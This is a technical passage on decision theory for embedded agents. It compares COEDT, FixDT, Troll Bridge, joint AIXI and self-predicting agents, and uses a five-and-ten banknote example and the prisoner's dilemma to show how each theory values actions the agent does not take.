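In Newcomb's problem, EDT's recommendation depends on how the limit is taken even without a fault, because trembles raise the same issue as exploration. For an agent that is certain it will take only the closed box, EDT would recommend taking both boxes in the limit if the predictor cannot foresee the trembles, and taking only the closed box if it can.

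COEDT narrows the choice of routes because only the oracle's answers vary, while the programs for the agent and the universe always run correctly. If the predictor is a program that runs the agent's code with the same oracle, an unusual answer that makes the agent take both boxes also makes the predictor expect this. COEDT therefore values taking both boxes at only £1,000, the contents of the transparent box. With independent trembles, the prediction might no longer match the agent's action, so the change that fixes the three-note problem could also stop EDT from recommending one box in Newcomb's problem.

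The agent can also cope with a fault included in the universe program. Suppose that, with probability one in a million, the machine grabs the $10 and does $100 of damage, whatever the agent's program returned. The expected utility is 9.9999 if the program returns 10 and about 5 if it returns 5, so the agent returns 10. The fault doesn't distort the comparison because COEDT conditions on the program's output, and the fault is equally likely for either output. Conditioning on which note the machine picked up would bring the distortion back.

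### Several agents

Taylor's post asks what happens when several COEDT agents play a game, and whether they reach good results. The prisoner's dilemma shows that the first question can have more than one answer. (The payoffs are again 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects.)

Suppose both players are certain to cooperate. A player uses nearby distributions to work out the value of defecting. If joint defection has probability e and each of the two outcomes where only one player defects has probability e², a player who defects will almost certainly face another defector. Defecting is then worth about 1, so both players prefer to cooperate. If the probabilities are swapped, defecting is worth about 3. A distribution needs only one suitable route through nearby distributions to be reflective, so mutual cooperation qualifies. Mutual defection also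 qualifies, because there is a route on which a player who cooperates almost always does so alone.

A reflective distribution can also mix all four outcomes, provided each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If one action were better for some player, the oracle would always have to choose it, so the distribution could not include all four outcomes. For example, the players could both cooperate with probability 21/32, both defect with probability 5/32, and reach each of the other two outcomes with probability 3/32. Cooperating and defecting are then both worth 1.75. COEDT does not select among these possibilities.

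Participants in the 2015 workshop had met a similar difficulty. They defined an "evidential equilibrium" as a limit of distributions in which each player maximises conditional expected utility, and found that it allowed mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A commenter then argued that the definition was equivalent to a much simpler and weaker condition, because one can choose the vanishing probabilities to make alternatives look bad. Someone replied that the definition was probably wrong, proposed another that also seemed to fail, and finally suggested something closer to trembling-hand perfection.

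Among academic game theorists, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus have also studied players of this kind. Their *Dependency Equilibria* analyses games in which the players' choices don't cause one another but may be probabilistically dependent in the players' beliefs. Each player maximises conditional expected utility, as EDT prescribes. Dependency equilibrium extends Nash equilibrium, in which the choices are independent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, by contrast, uses ordinary reflective oracles to construct players that converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, even when they begin without knowing the rules of the game.

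Sharing a payoff doesn't guarantee the good results Taylor asked about. If the two parts of the agent with three notes are separate players, they have identical interests and can still settle on the $10. Another forum comment points out that COEDT gives every action a conditional value, but doesn't require agents to behave sensibly in the unlikely cases that determine that value.

The comment proposes a stricter condition, that no agent should take an action if every possible result of it is worse than every possible result of the alternative. This should hold even on the supposition that another agent has done something unexpected. The condition would rule out the threat in the three-note example, because the $5 is worse than anything passing control could lead to. The commenter didn't know how to construct beliefs that meet the condition, but thought something like COEDT with infinitesimals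 might work.

### Choosing the best self-consistent belief

An agent with several self-consistent beliefs could choose the one under which it expects to do best. Demski describes a theory of this kind, called fixed-point decision theory, in the November 2023 post *FixDT*, and gives most of the credit for the ideas to Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat.

The theory is meant for situations where believing something affects whether it is true, such as magic that works only for people who expect it to. The agent starts with a function b that takes a set of credences p and returns the probabilities that would be correct if the agent held p. The theory has two rules.

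1. The agent's credences must be a fixed point of b, so that b(p) = p. Holding them then doesn't make them wrong.
2. Among the fixed points, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

Demski also requires b to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. Without continuity there might be none. For example, let X be the sentence "the agent's credence in X is below 1/2". If the agent's credence is below 1/2, X is true and the correct probability is 1. Otherwise X is false and the correct probability is 0, so no credence matches the correct probability. A continuous function can only approximate this jump, and has a fixed point somewhere as it falls from 1 to 0.

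In FixDT, the agent acts by choosing credences. Suppose a machine takes the $10 with probability p and otherwise takes the $5, where p is the agent's credence that it will take the $10. Every value of p is then self-consistent. The expected utility is 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when p = 1. The agent therefore becomes certain that it will take the $10, and the machine takes it. There is no 0/0, because the agent compares complete sets of credences and never conditions on an action it is certain not to take.

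COEDT also takes the $10, but it discards the $5 belief as unstable, whereas FixDT keeps that belief as a candidate and rejects it because it is worse. The two theories also differ in the prisoner's dilemma. COEDT permits both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while a FixDT agent that believes the other player's probability of cooperating matches its own can choose a fixed point in which both are likely to cooperate. Demski concedes that this improves little on EDT, since there is no account of how agents would learn to cooperate this way.

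Learning is the main difficulty, because the agent needs to know b before it can choose among the fixed points. In the banknote example, the true function returns p unchanged. Suppose the agent also considers a false hypothesis, under which the real probability of taking the $10 is always half of p. If it gives the two hypotheses equal weight, its combined function is

b(p) = (p + p/2) / 2 = 0.75p

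The only fixed point is p = 0, so the agent becomes certain that it will take the $5, and does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the agent has no evidence against the false one. The self-confirming mistake has moved from the agent's estimate of the note's value to its estimate of what it can control. Demski compares the problem to the rich trader's trick in the market.

Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. A fixed point is attractive if credences near it produce actual probabilities even nearer to it, and repulsive if they produce probabilities farther away. Suppose the machine exaggerates the agent's credence that it will take the $10, so that a credence of 0.6 produces a probability of 0.8 and a credence of 0.4 produces a probability of 0.2. Certainty in either note is then attractive, while a credence of 0.5 is repulsive. Hypotheses that push the agent towards an attractive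 point tend to make good predictions, so the agent can learn to trust them. But an attractive point can have a much worse outcome than a repulsive one. Here certainty in the $5 is as attractive as certainty in the $10, so discarding the repulsive points would not remove the belief in the $5.

A designer could change the machine so that only good beliefs are self-consistent. For example, if it takes the $10 with probability p + (1 − p)/10, the only fixed point is p = 1. Demski objects that the machine then needs information about which note is better, so it is doing part of the agent's job. It might as well choose the best action given the agent's beliefs, which would be ordinary decision theory.

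A later review of the post is more optimistic about restricting the agent to attractive fixed points. It describes an agent that controls one of two systems but doesn't know which. The other system behaves like a fair coin. If the agent's choices show up as a bias in one system's record, the agent gives more weight to the hypothesis that it controls that system, and it learns to use the right one. According to the review, this fails with repulsive fixed points. An agent could learn what it controls from a record of its choices in this example, but a belief that stopped it from ever trying the $10 would leave no such record.

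### Troll Bridge

Taylor also asked whether a version of the Troll Bridge problem could defeat COEDT. In the problem's general form, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". The post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Eisenstat, argues that a careful EDT agent will refuse to cross even when crossing would be safe.

The agent in this argument uses a chicken rule for probabilities. It is also certain of everything its logic can prove and gives probability 0 to everything its logic can refute.

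```
Agent:
    if P(cross) = 0, cross
    if P(stay) = 0, stay
    if crossing has the higher conditional expected utility, cross
    otherwise, stay

Universe:
    if the agent stays, return 0
    if the agent crosses because of its first rule, return -10
    otherwise, return 10
```

If the agent's logic is consistent, the first rule never makes it cross, so the agent could cross safely and get 10. But let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument then uses Löb's theorem, as the spurious proof about the banknotes did.

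1. Suppose that C is provable. The agent is then certain of C, so if the conditional expected utility of crossing is defined, it is −10.
2. Suppose the agent nevertheless crosses. Staying is worth 0, so it cannot have crossed because crossing looked better. It must have followed its first rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if C is provable, C is true. The agent's logic can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.
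5. The agent values crossing at −10 and stays where it is.

The argument would still work if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. The agent would give up 10 to avoid that loss, so it isn't weighing up a risk. A similar argument applies to an agent that explores and learns with a logical inductor. That agent might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing. An agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning can avoid this outcome if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good.

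The chicken rule was supposed to protect agents from spurious proofs, but here it makes a harmful proof possible. Dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common, according to the post.

Commenters disagreed about whether the agent is making a mistake. One defended an agent that crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good. Such a proof would also show that the agent's logic is consistent, which a consistent logic of this kind cannot prove about itself, so the agent has reason to fear the bridge. The post's author replied that an agent that uses probabilities could cross as a calculated risk, and compared the reasoning against crossing to bad reasoning in chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate by putting her queen in danger. She then reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so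 she avoids the move.

COEDT has no chicken rule and doesn't search for proofs, so Eisenstat's argument doesn't apply to it directly. But a simple troll that consults the oracle can still be a problem for it. Suppose that crossing safely scores 1, being blown up scores 0 and staying scores 1/2. The agent asks the oracle whether crossing is better than staying. The troll asks a separate question, whether crossing has more than a 1/2 chance of scoring 1, and blows up the bridge if the answer is no.

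If the oracle answers "yes" to both questions, the agent crosses safely and both answers are correct, so this distribution is reflective. Answering "no" to both is also reflective. In some nearby distributions, the probability that the agent crosses and the troll's answer is "no" is e, while the probability that it crosses and the troll's answer is "yes" is only e². Given that the agent crosses, it scores 1 with probability about e, so "no" is the correct answer to both questions. COEDT therefore allows the agent to refuse to cross for no good reason, but doesn't force it to.

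In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a post from April 2021, Demski looks for a solution to Troll Bridge in which the agent crosses and still respects logic fully, by giving probability 1 to whatever it proves and 0 to whatever it refutes. He notes that an easier way to pass is to use CDT, in a broad sense that includes any theory with its own account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. Eisenstat had presented the problem as an argument for CDT.

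## Agents whose prior gives every action some probability

An agent avoids 0/0 without exploration or limits if it never becomes certain of its action. It can do this by predicting its own actions, like everything else, from a prior that rules out no action. The prior is a mixture, meaning a list of hypotheses with a weight for each. Each hypothesis, or "universe", covers both what the agent does and what it gets. If at least one universe gives positive probability to every finite course of events, so does the mixture, however much evidence the agent collects.

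Here is a made-up mixture for an agent that chooses between the two banknotes every day.

| Universe | Weight | What the agent does | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settled** | 0.96 | Always takes the $5 | $5 every day |
| **Generous** | 0.01 | Takes each note with probability 1/2 | The value of the note |
| **Trap** | 0.03 | Takes each note with probability 1/2 | $5 for each $5 note, but no money ever again once it takes the $10 |

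On the first day, the agent's credence in taking the $10 is half of 0.04, or 0.02. If it takes the $10, it can't be in the settled universe, so it is in the generous universe with probability 0.25 and the trap with probability 0.75. The expected utility of taking the $10 is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the agent takes the $5.

This choice is evidence for the settled universe, where its probability was 1, over the other two, where its probability was 1/2. The agent's credence in taking the $10 falls to about 0.00002 after ten days and about 10⁻³² after 100 days, but never reaches 0. But the generous and trap universes lose probability at the same rate, so the odds between them stay at one to three and the expected value of taking the $10 stays at 2.5.

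Suppose both notes pay their face value. The settled universe then describes exactly what happens. The agent predicts its own actions and observations almost perfectly and has a defined value for every action, yet it takes the $5 forever. If the weights of the generous and trap universes were swapped, the agent would value the $10 at 7.5, take it on the first day, and find that it was genuine. The prior guarantees that the untaken action has a value, but the accuracy of that value depends on universes that the agent may never test.

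### The universal distribution

Researchers who study ideal agents use a much longer list, and call its weighted average the universal distribution. The list contains every probability distribution over sequences that a program can approximate from below, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. In an almost equivalent definition, a general-purpose computer runs random bits as its program, and the probability of a sequence is the chance that the output begins with it. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. Every finite sequence has a positive probability, because some program prints it.

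AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, uses a version of this list that contains only environments. An environment takes the agent's actions as inputs and produces percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward. AIXI has no credences about its current action, so it never has to divide by such a credence. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, remarks that for AIXI, "deliberation crowds out prediction". The drawback is that AIXI treats itself as outside the world. An embedded version has to include its actions in the sequence it predicts.

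### Conditioning on an action or on a whole policy

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) found two natural ways to extend EDT to an embedded agent that acts many times. In their model, a hidden state of the world can influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. For example, a parasite might make people fond of cats, so that petting a kitten is evidence of infection.

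The action-evidential rule conditions on the history so far and on the next action:

value of action a = the sum, over each possible percept e, of P(e | history, a) × (utility of e + value of continuing after e)

The policy-evidential rule also conditions on everything the agent plans to do for the rest of its life. Suppose a predictor pays a bonus today if it expects the agent to take the $5 tomorrow. A policy-evidential agent that plans to take the $5 tomorrow counts this plan as evidence that it will get the bonus, while an action-evidential agent leaves the plan out of its forecast. The two rules agree when the agent has only one choice left.

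Both rules need the agent's model to be "action-positive", meaning that it gives every action a positive probability after every history it considers possible. Everitt and colleagues require this because an agent can't deliberate about an action it can't condition on, which is also the problem in the banknote example. They admit that this makes the model wrong in one respect, because the agent follows a fixed policy while its model remains uncertain about what it will do. They assume that the model is otherwise accurate in the ways that matter, since they want to study planning problems rather than modelling errors. Their framework therefore doesn't cover a mistaken value for the $10 note, which is a modelling error.

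An agent that conditions on an infinite policy can get an undefined value even if its model is action-positive. In the made-up mixture, the probability that the agent takes the $10 on each of the first ten days is 0.04 / 2¹⁰, or about 0.00004, and the probability that it takes the $10 every day forever is 0. The probability that it always takes the $5 is 0.96. An agent that compared the two policies would get a value for always taking the $5 but 0/0 for always taking the $10, although no single action has probability 0. Everitt and colleagues note that infinite policies typically have probability 0, and they give their agents a finite lifetime to avoid this problem.

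### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the most direct way to embed AIXI. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies the universal distribution to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. It evaluates an action by conditioning on the history and that action, as the action-evidential rule requires. This gives more weight to universes in which the action was more probable, so the agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world. Every finite sequence has positive probability, so all the conditional probabilities are defined.

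Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything on its list of universes, so none of those universes describes the agent correctly. The usual proofs that a Bayesian learns to predict well therefore don't apply, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1, receives a reward equal to its choice, and observes nothing else. They don't mention the five-and-ten problem, but the environment has the structure of a repeated version of it, with 1 as the $10 note and 0 as the $5 note.

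They use a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. It shows that there is an infinite sequence in which every reward copies the action before it, but the universal distribution never fully learns the pattern. Infinitely often, the probability it gives to the correct reward falls below some fixed level under 1. The probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the whole series of correct rewards, given the actions, therefore shrinks to 0 over time. In ordinary AIXI's model, the corresponding probability stays above some positive number, because the reward equals the action in one environment on AIXI's list, and that environment loses no weight for failing to predict the actions.

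Normalising the universal distribution fixes this. The probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Normalising divides each of these probabilities by their total. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised model's probability for the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions.

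Together, the two results show that on the bad sequence, the probability of the wrong reward must become negligible compared with that of the correct one, or normalising would not help. The missing probability belongs to universes in which the sequence ends. For example, if the correct reward has probability 0.6, the wrong reward 0.001, and an ending 0.399, normalising raises the probability of the correct reward to 0.6 / 0.601, or about 0.998.

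Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI would behave when it picks its own actions. It might never produce a sequence as awkward as the adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to act well in reasonable environments, and they doubt that normalisation would be enough in environments that involve chance, though this is an open question.

For the banknotes, the more important limit is that the positive theorem covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. Suppose joint AIXI has chosen 0 and received 0 for 1,000 days, and now considers choosing 1. Two of the programs that fit this history and the new action are:

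- each reward copies the action, and the actions are 0 for 1,000 days and then 1
- everything is 0, except for the action on day 1,001

Under the first program, choosing 1 earns a reward of 1, and under the second it earns nothing. Neither program is obviously shorter, and the difference in length could depend on the programming language. A preference for simple universes therefore doesn't clearly favour the belief that the $10 note is worth $10.

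### An agent on its own list

Wyeth proposes running the action-evidential rule on a mixture of programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The resulting agent is also such a program, so the mixture includes it. The standard theorems then apply, and the agent learns to predict the sequence that it and its environment produce.

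Wyeth has the agent choose only its current action and predict its later ones, instead of planning them all. This lets it learn that it won't always be in control of what it does. Suppose radiation in one room of a nuclear disaster site makes a cleaning robot malfunction. AIXI would keep going back into the room, planning to behave properly this time, whereas an agent that predicts its own actions can learn to expect the malfunction and stay out.

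Wyeth also considers an agent that reads its own source code. It would presumably become certain of its future decisions, and would then seem to have to condition on something impossible. Wyeth answers that this can't lead to division by zero, because the mixture never gives probability 0 to a finite history. Wyeth calls what happens when learning pushes an action's probability very close to 0 an "as-yet under-specified open problem".

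The agent treats the code it reads as just another percept. Its mixture still contains universes in which it reads a program that returns 5 but itself returns 10, perhaps because the program belonged to another machine or because its own hardware failed. The agent therefore doesn't need to reason about a mathematical falsehood. But it now values taking the $10 according to what happens in those unusual universes, so the cosmic-ray objection applies to it as well.

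Wyeth describes a case in which the agent learns correct values for all its actions. Something in the environment sometimes changes the agent's choice, and every action always has at least a fixed, nonzero chance of occurring. Wyeth concedes in a footnote that this assumption builds in "a free exploration rate".

A more ambitious theorem in the same post was meant to work without exploration. It claimed that an agent does nearly as well as possible in a deterministic environment if it is confident enough that it is in that environment and will keep following its own rule. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take. The made-up mixture has the same weakness. Even if the agent raised the weight of the settled universe, which is the true one, from 0.96 to 0.999999, it would still value the $10 at 2.5 as long as the odds between the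 other two universes stayed the same.

### A self-predicting agent with accurate predictions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop the fullest theory of such agents. Most of them work at Google, and their main interest is in how agents that resemble one another can learn to cooperate. Their simplest self-predicting agent has a single mixture ρ (rho) over universes, and takes the action a with the highest value of

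Q(a) = (1 − γ) × expected reward after a + γ × expected value of what follows

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the future. To calculate the value of what follows, the agent assumes it will behave as ρ predicts. A more sophisticated version plans its next k actions and relies on predictions only for the actions after those.

Their theory needs the mixture to have two properties. The first, a "grain of uncertainty", is that every history and action has a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues point out that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. But payments are random in that universe too. If the possible payments are $0, $5 and $10, and each is equally likely, the expected payment there is $5 whichever note the agent takes. Including this universe ensures that taking the $10 has a defined value, but the universe contains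 no information about the note.

The second property, a "grain of truth", holds if the mixture gives positive weight to the universe that the agent and its environment actually form. The agent's predictions, including those about its own behaviour, then converge to the truth. Meulemans and colleagues show how to build a list large enough for this, using either reflective oracles or a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own mixture. The agent can ask the new oracle only a limited number of questions before each action, so it can't plan infinitely far ahead.

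The made-up mixture has a grain of truth, since it includes the settled universe, which is the true one, but its agent still never takes the $10. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs under which each agent's policy looks best to it and its observations never contradict those beliefs. "Always take the $5" is one such policy. In the proof, the agents can believe that any departure from their policy would be a disaster.

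An agent can sometimes correct such beliefs by experimenting. Suppose the trap universe cost the agent only one day's money. Trying the $10 would then lose it $2.50 on average that day, but would have a one-in-four chance of showing that the note was genuine, which would be worth an extra $5 on every later day. The expected gain is $1.25 per later day, so an agent that cares about more than two later days as much as the first would try the note. When the feared loss is permanent, as in the original trap universe, this argument gives the agent no reason to try it.

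Experience with one action can also improve the agent's estimate of another if some universes connect the two. Meulemans and colleagues give an example in which two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know that they are identical. Suppose each starts with credence 0.2 that the other has the same policy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. Both defect at first. Each time their moves match, their credence that they share a policy rises, and once it passes 1/2, both start to cooperate, although neither has ever seen the other do so. Their credence passes 1/2 when the total prior probability of policies that would have defected in every round so far falls below 1/4. If policies that always defect have a prior probability of 1/4 or more, the agents never cooperate.

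A universe in which every banknote pays its face value connects the $5 and the $10 in a similar way. Each $5 the agent receives is evidence for this universe over one in which payments are random, but not over the trap universe, where the $5 note also pays $5.

### The "sensibly off-policy" condition

An agent that plans only a few steps and predicts the rest of its behaviour might predict that it will act badly. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent still comes to act almost optimally by the standard of its own beliefs, if its mixture meets several conditions. The most demanding condition is that the mixture be "sensibly off-policy".

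Call the agent's shortfall the difference between two values, both of which it calculates from ρ: the value of acting optimally from now on, and the value of acting as it predicts it will. The condition requires that from some time onwards,

average of the largest shortfall after any action ≤ (1 + α) × average shortfall after the agent's own action

for some positive α smaller than 1/γ − 1. The averages are over the histories that ρ predicts for the agent's policy. If γ is 0.9, the factor 1 + α must be below about 1.11, and if γ is 0.99, it must be below about 1.01. The more the agent cares about the future, the less its shortfall may grow when it does something unusual.

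Once the one-step agent predicts its own behaviour well, its shortfall today is at most γ times the largest shortfall that any action could leave it with tomorrow. Under the condition, today's average shortfall is therefore at most γ(1 + α) times tomorrow's. This factor is below 1, so applying the bound to one day after another drives the shortfall to 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the factor is 0.945, and after 100 days the bound is about 0.35% of the largest possible shortfall.

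Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, suggested by another researcher, shows how the condition can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but it isn't certain that it would choose to swim rather than sink once in the water. Suppose staying is worth 5, arriving 10 and drowning −1,000, and the agent assigns a 2% chance to sinking. It then values jumping at 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. Its shortfall is 20.2 if it jumps but only 5 if it stays, because it could still jump later and swim. The ratio is about 4, far above the limit of 1.11.

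The condition comes from Self-AIXI, an earlier theory of self-predicting agents that Elliot Catt and colleagues published in 2023. Self-AIXI uses separate mixtures for the agent's policy and its environment. Wyeth objects that the Self-AIXI version of the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". In the island example, that version amounts to assuming that the agent already knows it would swim, although it has never jumped.

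The objection also applies to the newer theory. Meulemans and colleagues don't derive the condition from the agent's learning or from its prior. They say that proving that any suitable mixture satisfies the condition is an open problem, and they report that mixtures that favour short programs, as the universal distribution does, do not satisfy it. They don't need the condition if the agent plans further ahead as time passes, because it then relies less on predictions of its own behaviour.

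Neither version of the result would correct a wrong value for the $10 note, because both measure the agent's shortfall by its own beliefs. If an agent is sure that it will never get any money again after taking the $10, it believes that nothing it does afterwards will make a difference. Its shortfall after taking the note is therefore zero, and its mistake about the note doesn't violate the condition.

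Meulemans and colleagues also define a standard for agents whose beliefs about untaken actions are objectively appropriate. When an action has probability 0, this standard takes the missing values from a "dependency distribution" that a designer or a natural process supplies. For example, if two copies of an agent always act alike under that distribution, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is stable. The definition takes the values of untaken actions as given, so it can't explain how an agent would learn them.

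They conclude that agents need robust exploration to correct such beliefs, and mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts as if it were true. They leave adapting this method to agents that predict themselves for future work. The made-up mixture shows why it may need adapting. The agent tries the $10 only if it picks the generous universe, which has a weight of 0.01 on the first day. Each $5 it takes is evidence against that universe and roughly halves its weight, so the chance that the agent ever tries the $10 is about 2%. An agent that treated its actions as inputs, as AIXI does, would keep the odds between a generous environment and a trap at one to three. It would pick the generous one on about one day in four, and so would soon learn the value of the $10 note.
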